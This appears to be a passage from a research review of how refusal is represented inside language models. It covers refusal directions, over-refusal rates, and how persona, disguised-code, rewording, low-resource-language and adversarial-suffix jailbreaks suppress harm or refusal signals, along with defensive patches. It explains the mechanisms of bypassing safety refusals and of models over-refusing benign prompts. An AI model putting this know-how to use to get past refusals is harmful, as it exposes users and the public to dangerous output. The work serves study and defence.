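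At equal strength, the directions produce very different over-refusal rates, from 38% to 82%. But doubling the strength of the direction for treating the model as human gives almost exactly the same result as the crime direction at its original strength. The directions move the model along nearly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, but some move it further at a given strength. The test set was built so that the unsteered model refused half of the benign prompts, yet steering toward refusal sometimes gave a lower rate, so the scoring before and after steering may not be fully comparable.

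The form of the refusal changes more. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma with the direction for treating the model as human, all the refusals they classified cited the model's own limits. When they used the direction for unqualified advice, all the classified refusals cited safety or ethics. The pattern was less consistent in Llama 3 8B.

Removing the directions gave much less uniform results than adding them. In an older Qwen chat model, removing a single category's direction ended between 1% and 74% of refusals, depending on the category. In Gemma, no single category's direction ended more than 14%, but a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories ended 81%. The categories therefore seem to share a component that a direction computed from one category often captures poorly.

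To look for that component, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild an activation x from a small number of parts,

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_K d_K,

plus a constant. Each d_j is a fixed direction, and the number z_j gives the strength of latent j. Training keeps most of these numbers at zero, so only a few of the 16,384 latents are active on any one prompt, which often makes each of them easier to interpret than a whole activation.

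For each category, the researchers ranked the latents by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones. They kept the top 1,000, and about 880 appeared in all 11 lists. The rest were tied to particular subjects or styles, such as legal disclaimers. The size of this shared core is uncertain because a list of 1,000 probably includes latents that hardly distinguish refused prompts from answered ones, and because most categories used the same pool of benign prompts, which would make the lists more alike. Steering provides stronger evidence for a shared core. When the researchers steered with the average of just ten latents per category, refusal and over-refusal again rose together, and random latents had a much weaker effect.

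### Whether "one" and "many" conflict

So far, pushing a model toward refusal has had effects that fit a single refusal direction, while comparing categories or removing vectors one after another has revealed many. Both findings can be true of the same model, because many directions could trigger the same refusal response.

Many components can together produce a refusal signal that lies along one direction. Reblitz-Richardson traced the signal in OLMo-3-7B to attention heads, the units that copy information between tokens. The largest contributor supplied 11.7% of the refusal-specific effect, and reaching 80% took 67 heads.

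*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) tests how well one or more directions predict whether Qwen2.5-1.5B refuses a harmful prompt. It used 70 harmful prompts under a condition in which the model refused 41 and answered 29. The measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen refused prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one, so 0.5 is chance. The best single direction reached 0.73, the three directions with the most variance together reached 0.74, and a linear probe using every coordinate reached about 0.85. Kwon concludes that the decision to refuse is spread over many directions.

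A linear probe computes w·h + b, so it also scores prompts along one direction, w. If one vector w reaches 0.85, the gap from 0.73 shows that a simple difference in means is a poor choice of vector, as can happen when activations spread unevenly, but not that the boundary needs many dimensions. The sample is also small. The 95% interval for the probe's advantage runs from 0.05 to 0.33, and Kwon found no advantage in another model, SmolLM2-1.7B.

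The real conflict between the two views would be over how the inputs combine. The boundary is flat if a model adds two inputs and refuses when the sum is high enough, but it has a corner if the model refuses when either input alone is high enough. Removing both inputs ends refusal under either rule, so the removal experiments cannot show which rule a model uses. Testing that would require a series of activations in which both inputs have intermediate values. Without such a test, it is reasonable to describe these models as having several independent inputs that feed roughly one score, but the evidence does not establish this.

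### Harm and refusal at different tokens

One of the inputs is presumably recognition that the request is harmful. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for it by comparing activations at two positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last template token before the reply. The model has processed the whole request by the first position, but removing the template tokens still made models refuse far fewer harmful requests, which suggested that refusal forms between the two positions.

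The researchers first located two clusters, one of harmful requests that the model refused and one of harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which cluster the model's mistakes fell into. At the last template token, prompts clustered by whether the model refused them, so a harmful request that it answered lay among the harmless ones. At the last instruction token, prompts clustered by how harmful they were, whether or not the model refused them.

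Adding either the harm direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless instructions, so Zhao and colleagues needed another test to distinguish the two. They appended a question to each instruction, such as whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Models normally answer "No" for harmless instructions. Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

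The first result is more convincing, because the harm direction produced an answer opposite in tone to a refusal. The second may have a simpler explanation, since "No" is already a negative reply and a direction that merely promotes negative wording would also leave it in place. When a reader raised this point, the researchers agreed that their refusal direction may act shallowly, by bringing out refusal words. They expected mixed results if the model could answer in its own words.

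How separate the two directions look also depends on the layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B the directions were most similar around layer 12 of 32 and nearly perpendicular in late layers.

A small cosine similarity is weak evidence by itself. On XSTest, Kwon found a similarity of about 0.1 between a harm direction and a refusal direction in deep layers, and first took this as a sign that refusal depends on something separate from harm. Kwon then varied harm and alarming vocabulary independently, with 120 prompts in each group. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused every harmful prompt, with or without alarming words. It also refused 59% of benign prompts with alarming words and 8% of those without. Kwon withdrew the claim because the "refusal" direction had partly captured over-refusal of benign prompts with alarming words.

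Joad and colleagues also found signs that over-refusal has its own source. They computed one direction from benign prompts that the model refused and another from harmful prompts that it refused, each relative to benign prompts that it answered. The cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.10, so a direction learned from refused harmful prompts may reveal little about why a model refuses harmless ones.

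### What enters the refusal decision

The template token where refusal forms is unusually narrow. Reblitz-Richardson measured this with the participation ratio, an estimate of how many dimensions a set of activations spreads over. If s_i is the variance along the i-th principal axis, the ratio is

(Σ s_i)² / Σ s_i².

Four equal variances give a ratio of 4. Variances of 9 and 1 give 100/82, or about 1.2, since nearly all the spread is along one axis. At the last template position, the ratio was 8.6 in Qwen2.5-7B, 10.2 in Llama-3.1-8B, 12.8 in GPT-OSS-20B and 14.7 in OLMo-3-7B, although the activations have thousands of coordinates. At positions within the text, the ratio was above 33 in the three models with reported values.

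These figures describe how activations vary at one position, for any reason, so they are not counts of refusal mechanisms. They affect how to interpret angles, because two unrelated directions in a narrow space are often far from perpendicular. In OLMo-3, the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with a direction for moral judgment, while 95% of random pairs in that channel had similarities below 0.41. The corresponding figures in Qwen2.5-7B were 0.32 and 0.42, a much less clear result.

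To find out what information refusal uses, Reblitz-Richardson applied interchange patching to OLMo-3 with 42 pairs of matched requests that lead to opposite moral judgments. This technique copies part of the activations from the run on one request into the run on the other. Reblitz-Richardson copied the first k directions of a moral subspace, a set of directions that distinguish moral from neutral text, and measured how far the signals for refusal and moral judgment moved. The table gives the share of the full effect that each copy reproduced.

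| Directions copied | Effect on moral judgment | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Copying more moral content kept changing the judgment, but copying more than three directions had no further effect on refusal. Copying a single harm direction reproduced 0.33 of the effect on refusal, as much as any of the larger copies. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 uses a signal of harm and little of the model's wider moral knowledge. About three quarters of what drives refusal lies outside the moral subspace.

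The evidence is suggestive for one model but does not extend to all. The 95% interval for the overall gap between judgment and refusal includes zero (−0.07 to 0.39). OLMo-3 also refuses few requests whose harm lies mainly in the user's intent, which leaves little refusal to study. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effects for judgment and refusal were almost equal (0.79 and 0.85), so refusal in that model seems to use broad moral content. That may be why removing the refusal direction from Llama also damaged its moral judgments. The result for Qwen2.5-7B was inconclusive.

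### Where reasoning models decide

When a model reasons in text before replying, that reasoning can affect whether it complies, even after it has recognized harm at the end of the prompt. To measure how much the reasoning matters, Yamaguchi and colleagues gave four models 1,946 prompts and sampled five reasoning texts per prompt, then five replies per reasoning text. They scored each reply on the 0-to-1 compliance scale used in their removal tests.

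If every reply after one reasoning text scores 0 and every reply after another scores 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 across the prompt but zero once the reasoning is fixed, so the reasoning determines the outcome. Many prompts showed somewhat this pattern, and in all four models the scores varied less when the reasoning was fixed. In GPT-OSS-20B the average standard deviation fell to 0.003. Many other prompts led to refusal every time, so for those the experiment cannot show when the decision happened.

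The researchers then looked for the sentence in the reasoning that settled whether the model would comply. They took 32 prompts per model for which the outcome depended heavily on the reasoning, kept the first few sentences of a reasoning text, and let the model write the rest ten times. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the outcome was often settled after one sentence. On one prompt, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.00 and 0.98. The same sentences had similar effects in a second model trained on the same teacher's output. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was settled more gradually.

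This difference may come from training. The DeepSeek model was trained to imitate another model's reasoning, whereas GPT-OSS-20B was explicitly trained to reason about safety policies. But the models also differ in size and design, and the prompts were chosen because their outcomes varied.

Reblitz-Richardson found that reasoning could change GPT-OSS-20B's decision in either direction. When given the start of reasoning that argued a benign request was suspicious, the model refused all seven requests. When given reasoning that excused a harmful request, it complied with six out of ten, and with five out of ten in a repeat. An early signal of harm therefore does not determine whether such a model refuses. The samples are small, but the results agree with the sampling experiments.

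### Two kinds of failure and two kinds of patch

A model can answer a harmful request because it did not detect the harm, or because it detected the harm but did not refuse. Chua and colleagues found both cases when they measured successful attacks along the harm and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B. Attacks that assign the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but not the harm signal. Attacks that disguise a request as code suppressed both. Attacks that reword the request suppressed the harm signal, and the model complied even though the refusal signal was active. The projection onto one direction at one layer therefore does not fully determine whether the model refuses.

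In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) found a similar division across 18 languages in three open models. For languages with a moderate amount of training data, such as Turkish and Hindi, a linear probe could still separate harmful from harmless prompts, but the models often complied because the signal was too weak along the refusal direction. For some languages with very little data, including Yoruba and Zulu, the probe's accuracy fell nearly to chance in late layers. The study counted an attack as successful unless a judge labeled the reply a refusal, so confused or useless replies may inflate the attack success rates, but they don't affect the probe results.

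A toy model shows why these failures need different patches. Suppose a language model refuses when k × g is at least 5, where g is the strength of the harm signal and k is the strength of its link to refusal. Normally k = 1.

- A persona attack leaves g at 9 but lowers k to 0.4. The refusal score is 3.6, and the model complies.
- A disguised request keeps k at 1 but has g = 1. The refusal score is 1, and the model complies.
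- A harmless question has g = 2. Its refusal score is 2, and the model rightly answers.

Training that keeps k at 1 under persona attacks raises the persona attack's score to 9, so the model refuses it. This training doesn't help with the disguised request, where k was already 1. Lowering the threshold to 1 would make the model refuse the disguised request, but also the harmless question. The disguised request needs a patch that raises g, such as training examples that teach the model to recognize disguised harm. That patch would not help against the persona attack, where g was already high.

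A patch is more likely to generalize if it repairs the link between recognizing harm and refusing than if it improves recognition itself. Repairing the link could stop many attacks if they all leave the model's recognition of harm intact and weaken refusal in similar ways. A patch for recognition has to cover each way of hiding harm, unless the model learns something common to several of them.

Chua and colleagues built a patch, also called HARC, around the link. They fine-tuned models so that harmful prompts activate both directions and harmless prompts activate neither. For harmful prompts, the loss at a chosen layer is

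max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref),

where p_harm and p_ref are the cosine similarities of the activations with the two directions and m is the desired minimum. If m = 0.5, p_harm = 0.7 and p_ref = 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.4, so training acts only on the missing refusal signal.

A second loss of the same form applies to the model's reply, for cases where the harm signal was absent at the prompt. The researchers found that the signal often returned while the model was writing a harmful answer, strongly for persona and rewriting attacks and more weakly for requests disguised as code. Across four standard attacks, none designed to target the coupling, HARC reduced the average attack success rate by a factor of 4.67 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 in Qwen-2.5-7B, without increasing over-refusal.

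Another option is to use the harm signal directly. Zhao and colleagues built a filter that classifies a request by its position relative to the harmful and harmless clusters. On prompts that use persuasion to get harmful answers from a Qwen2 model, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. Such a filter catches requests that the model recognizes as harmful but answers anyway. It doesn't help when the model fails to recognize the harm.

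In the languages with the least data, even the main refusal direction barely separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, so Ifebi and colleagues conclude that a patch for these languages must improve the model's recognition of harm. They also fitted five-dimensional refusal cones to English prompts and found that only the first direction worked well across languages. The other four had little effect on the separation in other languages or made it worse, so a patch that strengthens the whole English cone could weaken refusal in those languages.

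## How abruptly activations cross from compliance to refusal

The removal and addition experiments compared replies before and after moving activations by a fixed amount, so they don't show what happens in between. Refusal might become steadily less likely as an activation moves, so that even a small shift helps an attacker a little. Or small shifts might have almost no effect until the activation reaches a boundary, where the reply changes suddenly.

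To see how abruptly an activation crosses from compliance to refusal, researchers have to follow one activation at a time, because averages over many prompts cannot show this. In the steering tests by Joad and colleagues, refusal rates climbed steeply with steering strength for some directions and gradually for others. But the share of refused prompts can rise smoothly even if each prompt switches abruptly, as long as the prompts switch at different strengths.

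### Flat stretches and sudden jumps

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, did this by blending two prompts. They took the activations A and B after the first layer, at the last token of each prompt, and measured

d(α) = ||F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))||,

where F is the rest of the model and α runs from 0 (the first prompt) to 1 (the second). When the prompts called for different next words, the output barely moved at first, then jumped, then barely moved again. When they differed only in a near-synonym, such as a cloud of "mist" or of "dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate, which suggests that both activations lay in one region. Over 1,000 pairs of unrelated book passages, the jump was steeper in larger models and after more training, and untrained models showed almost none. The models had at most 7 billion parameters.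 The researchers saw similar results in several other families, but not in Gemma.

The flat stretches, called plateaus, build up layer by layer. *Activation Plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) blended prompts in GPT-2 Large, an older open model, and found that each additional layer flattened the plateaus and sharpened the jump. Freezing the MLP outputs made the plateaus disappear, while freezing the attention outputs made little difference.

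A toy example shows how weak effects add up across layers. Each layer replaces a position s between 0 and 1 with 3s² − 2s³, which moves values below 0.5 toward 0 and values above 0.5 toward 1. Repeating this widens gaps that cross the midpoint and shrinks those far from it. After four layers, 0.4 has become 0.10 and 0.6 has become 0.90, so a gap of 0.2 has grown to 0.8. The gap between 0.1 and 0.2 has shrunk to less than 0.0001.

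### Tracing a circle through an activation

The most detailed map of this geometry is in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, by Matthew Finlayson and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire and several American universities. They studied four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their probe starts from an activation x and a direction u of length 1 at right angles to it, and traces the circle

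γ(θ) = ||x|| (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ),

where x̂ is x scaled to length 1. At θ = 0 the circle passes through x itself, and at 90 degrees it has turned entirely toward u. Every point on the circle has the same length as x, so the probe changes only the direction of the activation. On a straight line, the far points would have very large lengths, which made the results hard to interpret.

The researchers then pass every point on the circle through a block of layers f, which gives a new closed curve η(θ) = f(γ(θ)). Its speed, ||dη/dθ||, is the distance the output moves per unit of angle. The layers draw neighbouring points together, relative to the rest of the circle, where the speed is low and spread them apart where it is high. A basin appears as a dip in the speed and a barrier as a peak between two dips. In the toy example, the speed after four layers is about 5 (1.5⁴) at the midpoint and close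 to zero near the ends.

In many of the experiments, the researchers removed the preceding text except for a marker at the start, so the resulting maps mainly reflect the MLPs and leave out much of what a full prompt contributes through attention.

A circle through an activation in a random direction had a dip around the activation and peaks about 90 degrees to either side. Artificial activations had a similar dip, so a dip alone does not identify a natural activation. When a circle passed through two natural activations, taken from random positions in ordinary documents, there was usually a barrier between them, whereas two artificial activations usually shared a basin.

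Finlayson and colleagues tested whether barrier height could distinguish 128 new natural pairs from artificial ones. They made one set of artificial activations by sampling from a bell-shaped distribution with the same mean and covariance as the natural ones, and another by shuffling each coordinate's values among natural activations. The AUROC (the AUC described earlier) ranged from 0.938 to 0.996 across three models and both kinds of artificial activation. Barriers are therefore a feature of natural activations that simple statistics do not reproduce. But they separate almost any two pieces of text, whether or not either concerns refusal.

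The researchers interpret the basins as error correction, meaning that later layers undo part of a disturbance. In support, they found that artificial activations often shrink as they pass through a layer, whereas natural ones usually grow slightly. After more layers, the artificial activations come to grow like natural ones. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect, in which adjacent layers systematically cancel parts of each other's contributions.

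### Basins for refusal and compliance

Finlayson and colleagues looked for refusal in this geometry by computing a difference-in-means refusal direction for Llama 3 8B Instruct. They mapped the region around each token of the model's reply, with the refusal direction on one axis and a random direction on the other. When the model explained why the sky is blue, its activations lay in a basin on the compliance side, often with a shallower refusal basin nearby. When it refused a request about poisoning someone, the deep basin was on the refusal side, and there was often a shallow one on the compliance side.

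They then repeated the question about the sky and shifted the activation at the first token of the reply into the refusal basin. The model refused to answer. Although they shifted only that activation, the activations at later tokens also tended to lie in the refusal basin.

The result fits the idea that steering works by moving an activation over a barrier, but it is a visual case study of two requests in one model and gives no refusal rate. The shift was also stronger than in the usual method, which nudges every token, so its size may have mattered as much as where it landed. The later tokens may have stayed in the refusal basin simply because the start of the refusal was already in the model's context, much like the effect Yang and colleagues found with reasoning text.

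In the quantified test, Finlayson and colleagues computed a vector that shifts Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese, and compared ways of choosing how far to move activations along it. Their adaptive method moves each activation to the point of lowest speed in the neighbouring basin. The table shows the percentage of next tokens that were in Chinese or in another script, for 10,000 held-out tokens from Wikipedia and 10,000 from other web pages. The rest were punctuation and other neutral tokens.

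| Choice of strength | Other script, Wikipedia | Other script, web | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 17.2 | 18.7 | 59.2 | 58.6 |
| Fixed, tuned on Wikipedia | 11.2 | 8.2 | 68.1 | 74.8 |
| Adaptive | 10.6 | 6.6 | 69.1 | 77.9 |
| Best possible for each token | 4.4 | 3.9 | 79.1 | 82.4 |

The adaptive method did better than the tuned fixed strength on every measure, so the position of a basin helps in choosing how far to push. It cut the tokens in other scripts by 19% on web text but by only 6% on Wikipedia, and tuning a fixed strength had already brought most of the improvement. The study did not test whether aiming for the middle of a basin would also make refusal steering more reliable.

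### What happens when two directions combine

The earlier experiments left open whether separate inputs to refusal add up or whether either one alone can trigger it. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) introduced a method that could help answer this, although it was applied to concepts such as gender, wealth and language. The method rotates an early activation along one direction, then another, then mixtures of the two, each time until the response near the end of the model passes a threshold.

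Let a and b be the shifts along the two directions, each divided by the shift that is enough by itself. The researchers fitted the curve

a^p + b^p = 1.

If the effects add, p is 1, and an equal mixture reaches the threshold at 0.71 times the length that either direction needs alone. If only the total length of the shift matters, p is 2, and the mixture needs the same length as either direction alone. If each direction has an independent threshold, p is infinite, the boundary has a corner, and the mixture needs 1.41 times that length.

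For directions computed from contrasting prompts in Gemma-2-9B, the median p was 2.3, which gives 1.05. Random directions gave a p of about 2, and five other models gave similar results to Gemma. The models were slightly more sensitive to single concepts than to mixtures, but far from having a separate threshold for each concept. These measurements are of how far later activations move, so the corresponding value for the refusal decision could be quite different.

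Theories in which networks store many concepts in overlapping directions predict this kind of sensitivity, because such a network must keep real signals while suppressing interference between them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that plateaus could instead reflect general robustness learned in training, or a tendency to return activations to a curved surface where natural ones lie. All of these explanations predict that small shifts usually have little effect, but they may differ on which small shifts are exceptions.

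### Rounding errors near a tie

The boundary between two outputs can look completely different at a much finer scale. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. With three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each addition rounds down, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A language model performs billions of such operations, and small rounding differences can grow from layer to layer.

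*Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) examined how rounding errors affect Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B by making tiny changes to their input vectors. It found three regimes, depending on the size of the change. The smallest changes usually vanished in rounding and left the output exactly the same. Slightly larger ones could set off rounding errors that grew through the layers and had little to do with the direction of the change. Changes above that scale outweighed the rounding errors, and the output depended on their direction as ordinary calculus predicts.

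The second regime matters most when two next tokens are almost tied. Islam and colleagues constructed such a tie from the prompt "The capital of France is". They varied the input in two directions, by up to 10⁻⁸ either way in steps of 10⁻¹⁰, and recorded which of the two tokens scored higher. The higher-scoring token differed in about 16% of pairs of neighbouring grid points. The plane broke up into 779 to 866 regions, depending on the directions, in a pattern like television static. The researchers call this geometry fractal but do not measure its dimension.

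The raggedness seems to come from rounding in the arithmetic, and the underlying function seems to be much smoother. A single run gave an estimate of more than 900 for the model's sensitivity in one direction, above the theoretical maximum of 615. Averaging 100 runs with a little added noise brought the estimate close to 600. This shows that averaging can remove large rounding effects, although the test did not redraw the fragmented map.

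A tie between two tokens also may not lie on the refusal boundary. If the tied tokens are "I" and "Sorry", the model may refuse either way. On 100 plain harmful requests, Llama's top token at the start of the reply was on average about 1.9 times as probable as the runner-up (a gap of 0.62 in log-probability). The tiny changes hardly affected this gap.

### How often rounding changes a refusal

Ordinary use of a model produces rounding differences. Servers process several users' prompts together, and the size of the batch can change the order of additions and therefore the rounding. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared batches of 1 and 32 over 32,640 next-token choices in a model with half a billion parameters. The top token changed in 62 of them, or 0.19%. In all 62, the top two scores had been within 0.05 of each other, which was true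 of only 4.3% of all the choices. With more precise 32-bit numbers, no top token changed.

Changing the batch in which a prompt is processed rarely changes whether a model refuses it. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, ran the same prompts under different batch conditions on three small models. Automatic scoring flagged 63 possible changes, but a manual review confirmed only 17, or about 0.16% of the full set. Across 15 models, the automatically scored rate ranged from 0% to 2.39%, and changes toward refusal outnumbered changes toward compliance by 159 to 81. When Kadadekar reran 55 of the suspect cases, 22 changed label under standard software and none changed under software whose arithmetic does not depend on the batch, which is strong evidence that rounding caused those changes. Only one person did the manual review,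 and the rates may differ in large models.

Larsen reported much more instability. Even at temperature zero, where the random seed should have no effect, 5% to 12% of harmful prompts received different labels across seeds. Rounding may explain some of this. Judge errors probably explain part of the gap between the studies, since nearly three quarters of the changes Kadadekar flagged were scoring errors. In both studies, the model consistently refused or consistently complied with most prompts.

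### Ragged boundaries at the scale of words

An older experiment, reported in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Nguyen and Grover, 2024), found irregular boundaries at a scale far above rounding error. It gave six language models 128 pairs of numbers, each labeled "Foo" or "Bar", and asked for the label of a new pair, repeating this for every point on a 50-by-50 grid. A straight line separated the two classes, and standard classifiers drew a smooth boundary, but all six language models, including GPT-4o, produced scattered patches of the wrong label. Larger models did not have consistently smoother boundaries.

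Some of the irregularity depended on numerical precision. Storing Llama-2-7B's weights with 4 bits per number instead of 8 changed labels mainly where the model gave each class a probability near 50%. But reordering the examples in the prompt also moved the boundary, which rounding cannot explain.

Neighbouring points on this grid represent different numbers, and so different text, which means their activations may be far apart. A boundary that is smooth in activation space could therefore look patchy on the grid. These results are now mostly of historical interest, and the task was unrelated to safety, but they are a useful warning that a model can score well on test examples while its boundary between them is irregular.

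Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B only on the 128 examples in the prompt did not smooth the boundary, but fine-tuning Llama models on 1,000 classification tasks did. Models trained only on tasks with a straight boundary also had smoother boundaries on curved tasks and on tasks with three or four classes.

### Coarse and fine scale

The basins and the near-tie fragments can belong to the same boundary. The earlier model refuses when a score s is at least 5. If we add a rounding error r of at most 0.001 in either direction, it refuses when s + r is at least 5. Rounding can't change the decision for a request that scores 9 or a harmless one that scores 2. The decision can change with r only when s is between 4.999 and 5.001. The boundary is therefore ragged within that narrow band, but the regions on either side are stable.

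An MLP divides its input space into a huge number of small pieces, each with a different set of active neurons. Janiak and colleagues similarly distinguish these pieces from the stable regions, which appear to be much larger. Shinkle and Heimersheim found that neurons switched on or off at a higher rate near the jump between two plateaus, so the boundaries between these pieces seem to be concentrated where the output changes most. They also found that later layers moved blended activations away from the jump, which would leave few activations close enough for rounding to matter.

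The basin picture predicts that a small shift to an activation well inside a basin will fade, while a large one can carry the activation into another basin and change the reply. An even larger shift may overshoot. The rounding picture predicts that even a tiny change to an activation almost exactly on the boundary can flip the outcome either way, and that no direction of change reliably leads to compliance. Direction matters again once the change is well above rounding error.

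Rounding fragments are therefore unlikely to be the unconnected pockets in which a model complies with a harmful request. An attacker edits whole tokens and cannot aim for a gap 10⁻¹⁰ wide. If a prompt sits on the refusal boundary, the attacker can resend it at a nonzero temperature. A patch that moves the coarse boundary away from such a prompt also removes its rounding flips, so a developer need not repair each fragment separately.

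Neither study measured how natural attack prompts move through this geometry. Islam and colleagues used plain harmful requests and compared next tokens, and Finlayson and colleagues moved activations directly. A successful jailbreak might carry an activation over the barrier from refusal to compliance, in which case a higher barrier could stop it. Or its wording might place the activation in the compliance basin from the start, in which case the patch has to change where the model places the prompt.

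## Why one adversarial suffix works on many prompts and models

Researchers can measure how an adversarial suffix changes a model's activations by running the same request with and without it. A suffix found using one request often suppresses refusal on other requests, and sometimes on other models, an effect called transfer.

In 2023, Zou and colleagues found suffixes that transferred across requests and models. In 2024, Meade and colleagues found that this transfer was unreliable. Later results support both findings. In the related problem of prompt injection, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that suffixes made on a small Qwen model worked about 22% to 36% of the time on other Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

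### What a suffix does inside one model

Arditi and colleagues examined a single effective suffix in Qwen 1.8B Chat. They ran 128 harmful requests alone, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. At the last token before the reply, the activations for the requests alone had high similarity to the refusal direction. The random string barely changed this similarity, but the adversarial suffix lowered it to about the level of harmless requests.

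In one small model, the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally attended to the request. When an adversarial suffix was added, much of their attention shifted from the request to the suffix, and their contribution to refusal dropped sharply. This may explain why one suffix can work on many requests. If little information about the request reaches the last token, the content of the request matters less. But the evidence is weak because it comes from only one suffix in that one model.

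Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied the same effect on a much larger scale. They made 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, each for a single request, and tested them on 741 harmful requests. Most of the suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

To find which later tokens carry the suffix's effect, the researchers took 1,000 successful attacks and stopped one group of later tokens at a time from attending to the suffix. Nearly every attack failed when they did this to the template tokens just before the reply. They also copied the attention outputs at those tokens from a successful attack into a failed attack on the same request, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded. The suffix therefore works mainly through these few tokens, where Zhao and colleagues found that refusal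 seems to form.

At each layer, attention adds a vector Y to the last template token. Y is the sum of contributions from all the tokens that the position can attend to. If Y_T is the part that comes from a group of tokens T, such as the suffix, the dominance of that group is

D_T = (Y_T · Y) / ||Y||².

Suppose the suffix contributes (4, 1) and the request contributes (0, 2). Then Y is (4, 3). The suffix has a dominance of 19/25, or 0.76, and the request has a dominance of 6/25, or 0.24. The scores of all groups add up to 1, so a high score for the suffix leaves little for the request.

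In the upper half of Gemma's layers, the machine-found suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of other added text, including handwritten instructions to cooperate. Suffixes with higher dominance also tended to work on more requests, with a rank correlation of 0.55 at layer 20 across 350 suffixes (1 would mean an identical ordering). The relationship persisted when Ben-Tov and colleagues used only attacks that ended in refusal, so high dominance is not just a by-product of success. Still, dominance leaves much of the difference between suffixes unexplained.

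### Three measurements of a suffix

Dominance measures how much a suffix contributes at the last token, but not whether it moves the activation toward compliance. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) used three quantities to measure that movement relative to the refusal direction. Let v be the refusal direction, a the activation at the end of a request without a suffix, and a′ the activation with one.

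- Refusal connectivity is s = a · v. It measures how far along the refusal direction the request starts.
- Suffix push is Δ = a · v − a′ · v. It measures how far the suffix moves the activation against the refusal direction.
- Orthogonal shift is δ = ||(a′ − p(a′)) − (a − p(a))||, where p(a) = (a · v / ||v||²) v is the part of a that lies along v. It measures how far the suffix moves the activation in all other directions.

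The harmful activation (5, 5) from the earlier example has a refusal connectivity of 7 with v = (0.6, 0.8). If a suffix moves it to (2.2, 4.6), its component along v drops to 5, so the push is 2. The whole movement is (−2.8, −0.4), which has length √8. The component of this movement along v has length 2, so the orthogonal shift is √(8 − 4) = 2.

### What predicts success on another request

Ball and colleagues used four open models: Qwen 2.5 3B, Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each model, they made 100 suffixes for each of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. They then paired every suffix with the 99 requests it was not made for, which gives 990,000 pairs per model. An automatic judge scored the replies, and its scores matched a human reviewer's on 98.65% of a sample of 2,000.

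Some requests were vulnerable to many suffixes, and some suffixes worked on many requests. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but succeeded on others, which would be odd if each suffix exploited something particular to its own request.

To separate the influences, the researchers fitted a logistic regression for each model. It estimates the probability P that a given suffix makes the model answer a given request:

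log(P/(1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁s + β₂Δ + β₃δ + (terms for products of pairs) + u_request + u_suffix

The u terms account for requests that are easy to attack and suffixes that are strong for reasons the three measurements don't capture. The researchers rescaled each measurement to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 so that the coefficients are comparable. The product terms were mostly small. The table gives the main coefficients.

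| | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

All of these coefficients are statistically significant apart from the one for refusal connectivity in Llama 3.2. Suffix push has the largest coefficient in every model except Vicuna.

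A coefficient of 3.05 means that one more standard deviation of push multiplies the odds of success by e^3.05, or about 21, when the other measurements are at their means. This raises a 1% chance of success to about 18%. In Llama 3.2, the same change multiplies the odds by only 2.9, which raises a 1% chance to 2.8%.

The baseline chance of success also differs greatly between the models. With a typical request and suffix, and all measurements at their means, the fitted chance is 2.9% in Qwen but 0.06% in Llama 2. Increasing push by one standard deviation raises these to about 39% and 2%. Llama 2 has the larger coefficient for push, but a typical suffix would still nearly always fail on it.

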